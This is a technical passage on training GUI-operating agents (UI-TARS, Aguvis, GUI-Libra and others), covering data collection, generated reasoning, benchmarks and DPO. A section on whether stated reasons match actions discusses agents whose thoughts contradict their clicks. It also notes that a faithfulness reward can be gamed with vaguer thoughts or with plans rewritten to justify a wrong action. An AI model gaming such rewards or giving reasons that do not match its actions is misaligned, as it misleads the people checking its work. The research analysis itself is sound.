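Qin and colleagues found no public desktop trajectories to include, so they built a tool that records people working on PCs. Annotators wrote and reviewed the task instructions, then carried out the tasks, and the team filtered the results for quality. The recordings average 14.9 steps, but the team does not publish how many there are.

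Training then had three phases, each with better data than the one before:

| Phase | Data | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Continual pre-training | All the screen-reading, grounding, tutorial and trajectory data, but no corrected mistakes | – |
| Annealing | The best of the screen-reading, grounding and trajectory data, plus corrected mistakes | UI-TARS-SFT |
| DPO | Pairs of a mistaken step and its correction | UI-TARS-DPO |

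The first phase uses a constant learning rate, the setting that controls how much each update changes the model. During annealing, developers usually lower this rate and switch to cleaner data, so that the model ends up imitating the best examples.

The three phases used about 50 billion tokens in total, but Qin and colleagues do not report how many each phase used. Some of the tokens went to general knowledge about software. The 6 million tutorials, at 510 text tokens each, would account for about 3 billion tokens, excluding images, if the model read each one once.

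### Results on recorded tasks

Qin and colleagues tested UI-TARS on three offline benchmarks, using the model from the annealing phase without DPO. Multimodal-Mind2Web covers websites and has separate tests for new tasks, websites and subject areas. AndroidControl has a low-level version, with a human-written instruction for every step, and a high-level version with only the overall goal. GUI-Odyssey has phone tasks that span several apps.

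The table gives the percentage of steps that matched the recording, as reported by Qin and colleagues:

| Model | Mind2Web: tasks / websites / areas | AndroidControl: low / high | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 / 3.9 / 4.5 | 19.4 / 20.8 | 3.3 |
| Claude Computer Use | 53.5 / 47.7 / 56.4 | 19.4 / 12.5 | 3.1 |
| OS-Atlas-7B | – | 85.2 / 71.2 | 62.0 |
| Aguvis-7B | 60.4 / 54.6 / 56.6 | 80.5 / 61.5 | – |
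| Aguvis-72B | 64.0 / 56.5 / 58.2 | 84.4 / 66.4 | – |
| UI-TARS-2B | 56.3 / 50.8 / 52.3 | 89.3 / 68.9 | 83.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B | 67.1 / 61.7 / 60.5 | 90.8 / 72.5 | 87.0 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 68.6 / 63.5 / 62.1 | 91.3 / 74.7 | 88.6 |

UI-TARS was trained on recordings from all three datasets, so these tests mostly measure how well it handles new examples similar to its training data. UI-TARS-7B leads OS-Atlas-7B by 25 points on GUI-Odyssey but by only 1.3 points on high-level AndroidControl.

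Claude's grounding scores on the two phone datasets are probably too low. Qin and colleagues report a score of exactly zero on both and conclude that Claude's skills did not transfer well from websites to phones. But in the same study, Claude hit 83 percent of the targets on ScreenSpot and completed 27.9 percent of tasks on AndroidWorld, which runs real apps on an Android emulator. It would not have managed that if it could not hit anything on a phone. A mismatch in the format of its coordinates seems a more likely explanation for the zeros.

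Some newer models score higher than UI-TARS on AndroidControl, but not on GUI-Odyssey. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions*, list UI-Venus-Navi-7B at 76.1 percent on high-level AndroidControl, slightly above UI-TARS-72B. The same model scores 71.5 percent on GUI-Odyssey, well below even UI-TARS-2B. They warn that these scores can't reliably rank the models, because the models differ in training data, action lists and prompts.

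### What the comparison with Aguvis can establish

Qin and colleagues chose Qwen2-VL partly to make the comparison with Aguvis fair. Because both models use it, the base model can't explain the difference between them. On Multimodal-Mind2Web, UI-TARS-7B beats Aguvis-7B by 3.9 to 7.1 points and also beats Aguvis-72B on all three tests, so the change in training raised scores more than using ten times as many parameters did.

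Much of UI-TARS-7B's lead over Aguvis-7B comes from choosing and locating the right element. On new tasks, UI-TARS-7B picked the right element 73.1 percent of the time, against 64.2 percent for Aguvis-7B. Their scores for the type of action and the typed text were much closer, at 92.2 and 89.8. Better grounding could explain this, but so could better planning, because a model that misunderstands the task will also pick the wrong element.

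The AndroidControl scores are a poor basis for comparison. Qin and colleagues list Qwen2-VL-7B at 69.7 percent on the high-level version, eight points above Aguvis-7B. This gap probably reflects different test conditions rather than harm to the base model from Aguvis's training. Xu and colleagues describe their test data as out-of-domain, meaning unlike the training examples, while Qin and colleagues followed the settings of OS-Atlas. The Qwen2-VL score may also belong to a version that someone had already trained on these recordings.

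Aguvis's lack of desktop recordings is the clearest known difference between its training data and that of UI-TARS, but it can't fully explain UI-TARS's higher scores. On OSWorld, which tests desktop tasks, UI-TARS-72B without DPO scored 18.8 percent and Aguvis-72B scored 10.3 percent. The ratio is almost the same on AndroidWorld, at 46.6 percent against 26.1 percent, even though both models had trained on phone recordings.

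UI-TARS's training data also included more trajectories, screen-reading exercises, tutorials, different written thoughts and corrected mistakes. The overall advantage of its training is clear, but the contribution of each kind of data is unknown because Qin and colleagues did not retrain the model with any one kind removed.

### When a correct action counts as wrong

Suppose a form has empty boxes for a name and a postcode. The person in the recording filled in the name first, but the model clicks the postcode box. Either order works, but an offline test gives the model no credit. The test then shows the model the next recorded screen, with the name filled in, as if the model had done what the person did.

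*GUI-Libra* calls this partial verifiability. If the recording is correct, an action that matches it is valid, but an action that differs from it may also be valid. Let M be the average probability that the model takes the recorded action, and η the average probability that it takes a different valid action. The average probability of an invalid action is then 1 − M − η, but an offline test measures only M.

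*GUI-Libra* uses these quantities to derive a minimum success rate for complete tasks:

success rate ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

H is the number of steps. C measures how much more often a particular screen can appear when the agent acts than in the recordings, and it equals 1 if the frequencies match exactly. The formula adds up the risk of an invalid action over all the steps. It assumes that a task can fail only after an invalid action, and that the agent never reaches a kind of screen missing from the recordings.

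Two agents that each match the recording 75 percent of the time get the same score on the offline test, but the formula can guarantee them different success rates. Suppose the tasks have 15 steps and C equals 1. If the first agent takes another valid action 24 percent of the time, its chance of an invalid action is 1 percent per step, and it is guaranteed a success rate of at least 85 percent. If the second does so 20 percent of the time, its chance of an invalid action is 5 percent per step, and the guarantee falls to 25 percent.

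The UI-TARS results show a similar difference between offline and online tests. On high-level AndroidControl, the 72B model scores only 2.2 points higher than the 7B model. On AndroidWorld, the 72B model completes 46.6 percent of tasks and the 7B model completes 33.0 percent. Qin and colleagues conclude that offline tests alone may not measure what a model can do in running software.

Ambiguity may also explain part of the difference between UI-TARS-72B's scores on the two versions of AndroidControl. When each step has a written instruction, usually only one action makes sense, and the model matches the recorded action in 91.3 percent of steps. When it is given only the overall goal, it matches 74.7 percent. Some of the additional mismatches are planning errors, and others may be valid actions that the person recording the demonstration did not take.

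Behavior cloning has the same weakness during training, because it makes the recorded action more likely and the others less likely, including those that would have worked.

### Newer sources of demonstrations

*OpenCUA* (2025) addresses the shortage of desktop recordings with AgentNet, a dataset of people working on their own computers. Liu and colleagues count 18,000 AgentNet recordings on Windows and macOS and 5,000 on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The Windows and macOS recordings average about 18 steps.

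Liu and colleagues list OpenCUA-7B at 75.2 percent on AgentNetBench, an offline test made from the same kind of Windows and macOS recordings. OpenAI's computer-use agent scores 73.1 percent, Aguvis-7B 52.4 and the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B 48.0. OpenCUA's 27-point lead over the general model is large, but OpenCUA has an advantage on this test because it trained on recordings from the same project.

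The dataset can grow only as fast as people can record tasks. *OpenCUA* also acknowledges that its annotators may not know the most efficient way to do a task, in which case the model learns their unnecessary steps. Everyone recorded had to consent, so the data leaves out people who considered the privacy risk too great.

Many videos show people using software, but they don't come with a list of clicks and keystrokes. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) infers these actions by detecting when something happened on the screen, then working out details such as where someone clicked or what they typed. It extracted 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube videos without manual labelling, about five times as many as in Aguvis's second training stage.

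Further pre-training on these steps raised the success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, from 9.3 to 15.8 percent. Accuracy on AgentNetBench rose from 64.1 to 69.3 percent. The OSWorld-Verified result is especially useful because it comes from an online test, although the improved model still failed more than five out of six tasks on that benchmark.

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed training agents on pairs of consecutive screens before training them on full trajectories. They trained BAGEL, a model that can produce both text and images, on two exercises. In one, the model receives a screen and an action and must generate an image of the next screen. In the other, it receives two consecutive screens and must identify the action that led from the first to the second. Neither exercise includes the task instruction.

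They then trained it on ordinary trajectories and compared it with a model that had skipped the exercises:

| Trajectories used afterwards | Test | Without exercises | With exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 Windows and macOS | AgentNetBench | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| 18,000 Windows and macOS | AgentNetBench | 67.1 | 69.5 |
| 5,000 Ubuntu | AgentNetBench | 56.9 | 63.1 |
| 3,000 phone | AndroidControl, high | 71.1 | 72.0 |
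| 1,000 phone | GUI-Odyssey | 76.8 | 77.4 |

For the AgentNetBench tests, the exercises used 320,000 screen pairs from the 18,000 Windows and macOS trajectories. The second row is the best evidence that the exercises themselves help, because both models learned from the same recordings. The first row suggests that the exercises could reduce the labelling needed, since a model trained on all the screen pairs but only 2,000 full trajectories did as well as one trained on 18,000 full trajectories without exercises.

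The gain was largest when the later trajectories were from Ubuntu but the test was on Windows and macOS, because the exercises were then the model's only practice on the tested systems. The gains on phones were less than one point. Liu and colleagues suggest that the phone tasks were easier and that BAGEL may already have seen similar data. All of these tests were offline.

### Why flawless recordings do not teach recovery

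Annotators normally make sure that every recorded action is correct, so every screen in the training data follows only correct actions. Qin and colleagues point out that a model trained this way gets no practice recovering from errors.

If an agent clicks just beside the Submit button, the new screenshot looks the same as the last one, but the history now includes a click on Submit. In a flawless recording, a click on Submit leads to a confirmation page, so a model trained only on such recordings has no example of what to do next. It may keep clicking in the same place until it runs out of steps. Qin and colleagues describe agents that get stuck repeatedly clicking a button that does not respond.

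Offline tests don't show how one mistake can lead to another, because they return the model to the recorded path after every step. A wrong click counts as one failed step and doesn't affect the next screen. In running software, a wrong click can take the agent to a screen unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake. The guarantee from the formula in *GUI-Libra* no longer holds once the agent reaches such a screen.

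More recordings of the same kind would add few examples of recovery. The written thoughts in AgentNet help somewhat because they include reflections on mistakes. For UI-TARS, Qin and colleagues had annotators find errors in the model's own attempts and write the correct step, both at the point of the error and just after it. The recovery examples keep the wrong action in the history but leave it out of the loss, so the model can learn to respond to a mistake without learning to make it.

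## Training the model to reason before each action

A recording of someone using software contains screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, but not the person's reasons. If the person skipped the first search result and opened the second, the recording doesn't show whether they noticed a date, recognized a name or guessed. So the thoughts that UI-TARS and Aguvis learn to write must come from another source.

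*GUI-Libra* measured how much reasoning the public datasets contain. Multimodal-Mind2Web, GUIAct and AMEX have none, and AndroidControl has 11 tokens per step, about one short sentence. The Aguvis collection, which reuses these recordings, averages 56 or 85 tokens depending on the version, and *GUI-Libra*'s own data averages 210. Language models generated nearly all of the added text.

### The inner monologue in Aguvis

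Xu and colleagues call this text an inner monologue and divide it into three parts. The model first describes what is on the screen, then writes a thought about how to proceed, and finally writes a low-level instruction for itself. For the web form in the earlier example, the description might be that every field is filled in and a red Submit button is near the top right, the thought might be that the only remaining step is to send the form, and the instruction might be "Click the Submit button." The model then outputs the command with the coordinates. Because the low-level instruction resembles the descriptions the model practised on in the grounding stage, it reduces the planning problem to a task the model has already learned.

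The team had GPT-4o write the monologues from the task, the earlier actions and the action the person took next. In a sample they checked, 86.7 percent of the monologues fitted both the recorded action and the overall goal. Another 7.8 percent were wrong because of flaws in the recording, such as unnecessary clicks. In the other 5.5 percent, the recording was clean but GPT-4o misidentified the purpose of the action. If the faults fell randomly across steps, only about three in ten trajectories of eight or nine steps would have no faulty monologue.

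Training on these monologues took little computation. The 7-billion-parameter model took up to five hours to train for grounding and one hour for planning and reasoning, on the same machines. The 72-billion-parameter model took 30 hours for grounding and six for planning and reasoning.

Xu and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of the training at a time. Removing the planning and reasoning stage reduced step accuracy more than removing the grounding stage did. That stage also contains all the trajectories, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the monologue. The researchers credit the monologue with much of the gain, arguing that it makes the model reason about the current step and then stays in the input as context for later steps. Adding low-level instructions to the training data also made the model's actions more accurate.

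Another of their tests changed only how the trained model was used. Aguvis can write a monologue before giving a command or go straight to the command, and developers can force it to write the monologue. Forcing it to do so reduced grounding errors by 20 percent compared with letting the model choose. The monologue adds no information about the image, so it probably helps because the target is easier to locate from "click the Submit button" than from "whatever I need next." Xie and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewrote the instructions in OSWorld-G to be more explicit.

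### Six million tutorials

Each monologue explains a single step. Qin and colleagues used online tutorials to give the model broader knowledge of how people complete tasks in software. These tutorials mix text with screenshots and often explain why a step is needed.

The UI-TARS team collected software tutorials from MINT and OmniCorpus, two huge collections of web pages with text and images, of which only a small fraction are tutorials. They trained a simple text classifier on hand-picked tutorials and random other pages, and used it to discard most of the irrelevant material. A language model then removed pages that the classifier had wrongly kept. The team repeated both steps several times to find more good tutorials. They then removed duplicates, first by web address and then with a hashing method that detects near-copies. Finally, a language model rewrote the remaining text and dropped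 anything irrelevant or poor.

About 6 million tutorials remained, with an average of 3.3 images each. The tutorials can teach a model, for example, that a word processor keeps its margin settings under a Layout tab, but they can't replace trajectories because they don't include the exact clicks.

### Writing a thought for a known action

Qin and colleagues then added thoughts to their trajectories in two ways. The simpler method, ActRe, goes through a trajectory in order and asks a vision-language model for one thought at a time:

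tₙ = VLM(instruction, (o₁, t₁, a₁), …, (oₙ₋₁, tₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁), oₙ, aₙ)

The last item, aₙ, is the action the person took, so the model is given the answer before it writes the reasoning. The prompt encourages five patterns of reasoning: breaking the task into parts, keeping the overall goal in view, noticing when a part is finished, trying something out when the screen is ambiguous, and reflecting on errors.

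Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this method can produce thoughts that superficially match the action but contain no reasoning that would lead to it. For example, a model told that the person opened the second search result may write, "The second result looks most relevant, so I will open it." This is plausible, but it doesn't help an agent choose between two results when it hasn't been told which one to open.

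A short calculation shows how serious this is. Let h(a | s) be the probability that a person takes action a in situation s, and q(t | s, a) the probability that the annotating model writes thought t after learning the action. A model that imitated the resulting data perfectly would take action a with probability:

Σₜ h(a | s) × q(t | s, a) = h(a | s)

Summing over all possible thoughts removes them from the calculation, because their probabilities add up to 1. A perfect imitator would therefore choose the same actions as a model trained without thoughts. Thoughts can still help real models, which imitate imperfectly, because writing about the screen may help them use details they would otherwise miss. Any benefit has to come from this, since the thoughts contain no new information about which action is right.

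With ActRe, the model also writes justifications for recorded actions that are wrong. *GUI-Libra* reports that roughly 20 percent of AndroidControl's labels have errors in the action type or coordinates.

*VideoAgentTrek*, which extracts actions from YouTube videos, gives its annotating model even more hindsight. The model receives the action, the screen before it, the screen after it where available, and the speech from the minute before and the minute after. It then has to write a thought of four to eight sentences in the first person, which can include the presenter's actual reason for the step if the presenter explained it aloud.

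### Sampling the thought and the action together

In the other method, thought bootstrapping, an early version of UI-TARS writes a thought and an action without seeing the recorded action. It receives only the instruction, the history and the current screen, as it would in real use. It tries repeatedly, up to a set limit, and Qin and colleagues keep a thought only if the action that followed it matches the recorded one.

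This is a real improvement, because every surviving thought came before its action and could have influenced it. The probability that a particular thought survives a try is proportional to:

P(t | s) × P(recorded action | s, t)

The filter therefore favors thoughts that make the recorded action more likely, whether or not their reasoning is sound. Suppose 60 percent of the model's thoughts about a screen are sound and lead to the recorded action nine times out of ten, while the other 40 percent are flawed and lead to it three times out of ten. Flawed thoughts then make up 0.12 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 18 percent, of the thoughts that pass the filter, down from 40 percent before filtering.

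On easy screens, it may have no effect. If one large button is the obvious choice and the model clicks that button 95 percent of the time regardless of the thought it wrote, the share of flawed thoughts stays at 40 percent.

On hard screens, the filter can let through bad reasoning. If the model has no idea what to do and picks the recorded action by luck 5 percent of the time, it has a 56 percent chance of at least one match in 16 tries (1 − 0.95¹⁶), and the explanation attached to that match will be bad. More tries fill in more of the missing thoughts but also let in more lucky matches. The filter can also reject good reasoning, such as a sensible argument for filling in the postcode before the name when the person did it the other way round.

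So bootstrapping reduces after-the-fact justification but doesn't eliminate it. The early model may also have learned to write thoughts from the ActRe data, and if so, it would repeat some of the same empty phrases. Qin and colleagues consider the bootstrapped thoughts better, but they don't report how many survived or compare models trained on each kind of thought. They wrote thoughts in both Chinese and English, and also kept the original trajectories, without thoughts, in the training data.

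*GUI-Libra* gives its annotating model the recorded action only as a reference, and the model may choose another if there is good reason to. It then filters the steps with two checks. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model predicts the action ten times, and the step is kept only if at least three predictions match the recording. In the second, a larger Qwen model draws a box around the element named in the annotation, and the recorded click must fall inside it. This second check catches some mismatches that bootstrapping can miss, such as text about one button followed by a click on another. Together, the checks reduced 170,000 steps to 81,000. However, the first check discards steps that are hard for the smaller model, which may be where an agent most needs good reasoning.

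### Recording people as they think aloud

For UI-TARS-2, ByteDance tried to collect from people the reasons for their actions. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, a pilot study first added reasoning to actions that people had already recorded. This failed because it was nearly impossible to reconstruct what the person had been thinking. People can make the same click for many different reasons, and the recording rarely shows which one applied.

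The team switched to a think-aloud protocol, in which people speak their thoughts while doing a task. The recording tool runs on the participants' own computers during normal use. Speech recognition turns the audio into text, a language model cleans up the text, and the software matches it to the actions on the screen. Two annotators review the data.

The team recruited experts to demonstrate complex tasks and novices to attempt tasks they didn't know how to do. The novices had to explore, make mistakes and search the web for help. Their recordings can show how a person works out what to do next when the first idea fails, which polished demonstrations leave out.

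Think-aloud data avoids the main weakness of ActRe because the person speaks before or during the action. But people don't say everything they notice, and after a language model rewrote the transcript, the team used software to vary the wording and "enrich reasoning chains". Some of the reasoning in the final text may therefore come from a model rather than the person. UI-TARS-2 also trained on all the data from the original UI-TARS, including its generated thoughts. Think-aloud annotation is expensive and may produce a better model, but ByteDance does not report a comparison between a model trained only on spoken thoughts and one trained only on generated ones.

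### Acting with and without thoughts

Qin and colleagues trained UI-TARS on trajectories with and without thoughts, so they could use the prompt to switch thoughts on or off. They tested UI-TARS-7B on Multimodal-Mind2Web, AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey, three datasets that had also supplied training data. When the model gave one answer per step, it did slightly worse if it wrote a thought first. Qin and colleagues explain that a thought may mention an object that isn't on the screen or draw a wrong conclusion, and the model then acts on the error.

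They also let the model produce 16 or 64 answers per step and scored the best one. Writing thoughts gave a clear advantage here, which the researchers attribute to variety, since more varied answers are more likely to include the correct action. If each of 16 independent answers has a 20 percent chance of being right, at least one will be right 97 percent of the time, while a model that repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra tries. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* similarly found that reasoning made an agent's decisions more diverse but often less stable.

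An agent working in real software can't use this advantage directly, because it has to carry out one action without being told which of its 16 candidates is right. The result shows that the model can produce good actions, but it would need a reliable way to choose them to benefit.

On AndroidWorld, by contrast, which had no matching training data, thoughts helped both the 7B and the 72B model significantly, even with one answer per step. Qin and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps with unfamiliar tasks. They may be right, but AndroidWorld is also the only online test of the four. In an online test, the agent's earlier thoughts can serve as notes and help it notice that something has gone wrong, which matters much less offline.

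*GUI-Libra* ran a fuller version of this experiment in 2026. It compared 3-billion-parameter models that had been through both supervised fine-tuning and RL, using corrected versions of two offline tests. The table gives percentages of completed tasks for AndroidWorld and of correct steps for the others:

| Use of thoughts | AndroidWorld | AndroidControl, high | AndroidControl, low | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
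| In training and in use | 25.2 | 55.8 | 89.5 | 42.7 |
| In training only | 18.3 | 52.0 | 88.2 | 42.5 |
| Neither | 12.2 | 48.7 | 85.2 | 43.4 |

Thoughts made almost no difference on Mind2Web, helped somewhat on AndroidControl and doubled the success rate on AndroidWorld. A model trained with thoughts (middle row) did better on AndroidWorld than one trained without them, even when neither wrote any during the test. Learning to explain actions seems to improve the choice of action. But AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so the gap between the lower two rows is about seven tasks.

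Before RL, the same model showed the pattern that Qin and colleagues had found. Turning thoughts off raised its Mind2Web score from 32.0 to 37.1 percent but lowered its AndroidWorld score from 13.0 to 8.7 percent. Two projects with different training data have thus found that a model can score higher on recorded steps without thoughts and still complete fewer tasks.

### How long a thought should be

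Longer thoughts slow the agent down. The standard version of UI-TARS-2 generates 29.6 tokens per second, so an 85-token thought would add about three seconds to every step and a 210-token thought about seven.

Written thoughts can also make clicks less accurate. *GUI-Libra* found that accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 fell as answers grew longer. Harder screens may lead to longer answers, so this alone doesn't prove that length is the cause. But training with long thoughts lowered accuracy substantially, while training on the same steps without them lowered it only slightly. *GTA1* also found that written thoughts lowered accuracy on professional software.

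*GUI-Libra* narrowed the gap by giving extra weight to actions and coordinates and including examples without thoughts, but the 7B model still hit 83.4 percent of targets when it wrote thoughts and 86.8 percent when it didn't. After RL, it hit 89.3 percent with thoughts and 88.5 percent without. The 3B model's gap of almost five points also disappeared. RL rewards the model only when the final action is right, so it discourages thoughts that lead to a bad click, whereas supervised fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing the thought whatever action follows.

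RL also changed the length of UI-TARS-2's thoughts. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* says that the average length per step fell steadily on ordinary GUI tasks. ByteDance suggests that agents make progress on these tasks mostly by acting and seeing what happens, so further reasoning doesn't help once the model can predict the right action. In games, thoughts grew longer when the model reached a harder level and shorter as it mastered that level, which fits the idea that the model writes more when it has more to work out.

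Another possible cause of the fall is the length penalty that ByteDance added to the reward in some settings to stop the agent from running indefinitely. The report doesn't say whether this penalty affected the thoughts. RL also doesn't always shorten thoughts. In *GUI-Libra*, answers with reasoning grew slightly during RL, from 200 to 207 tokens for the 3B model and from 170 to 176 for the 7B model. That training scored single recorded steps, so the model could not learn that trying something is sometimes more efficient than thinking about it.

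### Whether the stated reason matches the action

A thought is useful to a person checking the agent only if it has something to do with what the agent does. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) sorts each step by comparing the recorded action with both the action the model took and the action its thought implied:

| | Model's action matches the recording | Model's action differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought implies the recorded action** | Both correct | Execution gap |
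| **Thought implies another action** | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

When the correct action is to click Submit, an execution gap occurs if the model writes "click Submit" but clicks Cancel, and a reasoning gap occurs if it writes "click Cancel" but clicks Submit. Thought bootstrapping checks only the action, so it removes examples with wrong actions but keeps the reasoning gaps. An ordinary accuracy score also counts reasoning gaps as successes.

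These gaps are hard to measure because a program or another model has to work out which action the thought implies. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) examined this problem in language-model agents that don't operate a GUI. A program that searched the free text for the model's conclusion found a mismatch with the action in 26.4 percent of cases for one model and 22.0 percent for another. Most of this was measurement error, because the models had mentioned several options before choosing, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger," and the program often picked the wrong one. When the models marked their conclusion with an explicit tag, the gap was small. If a study reports a high mismatch rate for a GUI agent, it is therefore important to check how the researchers read the thoughts.

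In the mobile navigation study that found reasoning less stable, mismatches between thought and action were also strongly associated with failure. This doesn't show that the mismatches caused the failures, since a confusing screen could produce both.

One possible remedy is to reward the model when its action matches its thought. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) uses fixed rules to score each step from −1 to 1. The score is negative if the thought is to type but the model clicks, positive if the action type, text and swipe direction all fit the thought, and about 0 if the thought is vague. The reward is (score + 1) / 2, so a vague thought earns about 0.5, more than a clear thought that the action contradicts. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by writing vaguer thoughts.

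*PACT* (2026) raises the more basic objection that when the plan is right and the click is wrong, the model can earn the reward for agreement by changing its plan to justify the click. ActRe can build the same fault into the training data. Some versions of ordinary RL can also make a correct plan less likely when a bad action follows it, because they apply one penalty to the whole answer.

*PACT* instead looks for answers in which the recording supports the plan but the action contradicts it. In one example, a model wrote that it would swipe down and then moved the finger up. The method leaves the plan unchanged and trains the model to produce the action that carries it out, so it cannot correct a wrong plan. In tests that held the plan fixed, the training made the model better at executing valid plans.

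## Correcting the model's own mistakes with preference tuning

Adding thoughts to a recording doesn't change which screens it contains, so the model still gets no practice with the screens that its own mistakes lead to. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026), from the company StepFun and three universities, calls these screens off-trajectory states. A trained model tends to repeat a small set of errors, and most of its failures begin early in the task. So the best way to find the screens it needs to practise on is to let it attempt tasks and see where it goes wrong.

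### Rounds of practice on virtual PCs

Qin and colleagues did this for UI-TARS with a cycle they call online trace bootstrapping. It runs on hundreds of virtual PCs, which are simulated computers that can run side by side. In round n, the current model Mₙ attempts a set of tasks, some written by people and some by a model. The team filters the attempts and trains the model on those that remain:

Mₙ₊₁ = FineTune(Mₙ, filtered attempts of Mₙ)

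Annotators then refine or extend the task instructions, and the new model starts the next round.

The filter has three levels. Fixed rules first remove attempts with obvious faults, such as repeated actions that change nothing on the screen. A vision-language model then scores the rest, and the team drops any attempt below a set score. Finally, people inspect some of the remaining attempts and, where they find an error, keep only the steps before it for training.

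Cutting attempts short saves good work, but it also leaves fewer examples of the last steps of a task, including the decision to stop. In *EvoCUA*, a paper on an agent from the Chinese company Meituan, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that the number of these examples was the most important thing to control in their training data. The agent stopped too early when trained on too many successful endings and didn't stop at all when trained on too few.

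A cycle like this also favors tasks the model can already do, because those produce most of the attempts that pass the filter. Xue and colleagues describe successful attempts as clean but short on new information. Failed attempts are much messier, but they contain the situations the model can't yet handle. ByteDance later began using some of the rejected attempts. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, good attempts go into SFT and weaker ones go into the earlier pre-training stage, where quality matters less.

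### Two corrections for one mistake

The filter removes mistakes, so the model can't learn from the filtered data how to handle them. To teach this, annotators write two corrections for each mistake, one for the mistaken step and one for the step after it. Qin and colleagues call training on these corrections reflection tuning.

In their example, the agent has to bookmark a web page but clicks the close button. The table shows the two training pairs that result, with an invented action in the last cell:

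| | Error correction | Post-reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Current screen | The page is open | The page has closed |
| Preferred step | Click the bookmark button | Note the mistake and reopen the page |
| Rejected step | Click the close button | Whatever the model did next, such as bookmarking a different page |

In its post-reflection thought, the agent has to acknowledge the mistake and deal with its effects. It can try the bookmark button again once the page is back.

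Qin and colleagues first use the preferred steps for ordinary SFT. In the post-reflection example, the click on the close button stays in the input but doesn't count toward the loss. If it did, this example would teach the model to close the page when it is open, while the other would teach it to click the bookmark button.

The StepFun project tested this choice on its own data, in which a model makes mistakes early in an attempt but the attempt ends successfully. Training only on the successful ending gave better results than training on the whole attempt.

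### How DPO uses the rejected step

SFT on a corrected step makes the alternatives less likely as a group, without singling out the mistake the model made. DPO singles out that mistake because it trains on both the corrected step and the mistaken one.

The method starts from a model of preferences. Let s be the situation, meaning the instruction and the history so far. Let a′ be the corrected action and a the mistaken one, and let r(s, a) be a reward, a number for how desirable an action is. The probability that a′ is the better action is then:

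P(a′ is better than a) = exp r(s, a′) / (exp r(s, a′) + exp r(s, a)) = σ(r(s, a′) − r(s, a))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If both actions have the same reward, the probability is 0.5. If the corrected action's reward is higher by 1, it is 0.73.

One way to use this formula is to train a separate model to predict the rewards and then apply RL. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can badly affect the result. DPO avoids the separate model by means of a known result. Suppose the goal is to earn as much reward as possible while paying a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The best possible model π is then:

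π(a | s) = π_SFT(a | s) × exp(r(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

π_SFT is the model after SFT, β sets the size of the penalty, and Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_SFT(a | s)] + β log Z(s)

The last term is the same for both actions, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the preference formula gives the loss for one pair:

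loss = −log σ( β log [π_θ(a′ | s) / π_SFT(a′ | s)] − β log [π_θ(a | s) / π_SFT(a | s)] )

π_θ is the model in training, and π_SFT is now a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. The first fraction measures how much more likely the corrected action has become since training began, and the second does the same for the mistake. Training averages this loss over all the pairs and adjusts π_θ to reduce it.

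At the start, the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and both logarithms equal 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of clicking the bookmark button, from 0.2 to 0.4, and halves that of clicking the close button, from 0.4 to 0.2. With β = 0.1:

0.1 × log 2 − 0.1 × log 0.5 = 0.139

σ(0.139) = 0.535

loss = −log 0.535 = 0.626

The loss falls only slightly, so training keeps pushing the model to change. With β = 0.5, the same change would lower the loss to 0.405. A larger β therefore keeps the model closer to where it started.

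The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two actions have changed relative to each other, so it can fall even when the right action becomes less likely. Suppose the probability of clicking the bookmark button fell from 0.2 to 0.1 while that of clicking the close button fell from 0.4 to 0.05. The loss would again be 0.626, but the probability of doing something else would have risen from 0.4 to 0.85, and the pair doesn't show whether those other actions are any good. Developers who use DPO should therefore check the probability of the corrected action as well as the loss.

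Some researchers count DPO as a kind of RL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) places it among the offline methods, which learn from stored data.

### What changed on OSWorld

Qin and colleagues tested UI-TARS before and after DPO on the 369 desktop tasks of OSWorld, with a budget of 15 steps per task. Each score is the average of three runs:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Gain in points | Gain in tasks |
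|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 17.7 | 18.7 | 1.0 | about 4 |
| UI-TARS-72B | 18.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | about 14 |

The smaller model's gain could easily be chance. If every attempt were independent, chance would typically shift the difference between two such averages by about 1.6 points. The real figure is probably lower, because an agent tends to pass or fail the same tasks each time. The larger model's gain is more than twice that size and much harder to explain by chance.

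Qin and colleagues credit the gain to the rejected steps, which they say help the model tell good actions from poor ones. This is plausible, but the DPO model also had more training than the SFT model. They would have needed a third model, trained for longer on the preferred steps alone, to separate the two explanations.

It's also unclear how much DPO helps beyond OSWorld. Qin and colleagues published DPO results only for that benchmark, which they say gains the most from the DPO phase. That suggests smaller gains elsewhere, but they give no figures, so on some tests DPO may have made no difference or even lowered scores. OSWorld also resembles the training conditions, since the correction pairs came from attempts on virtual PCs.

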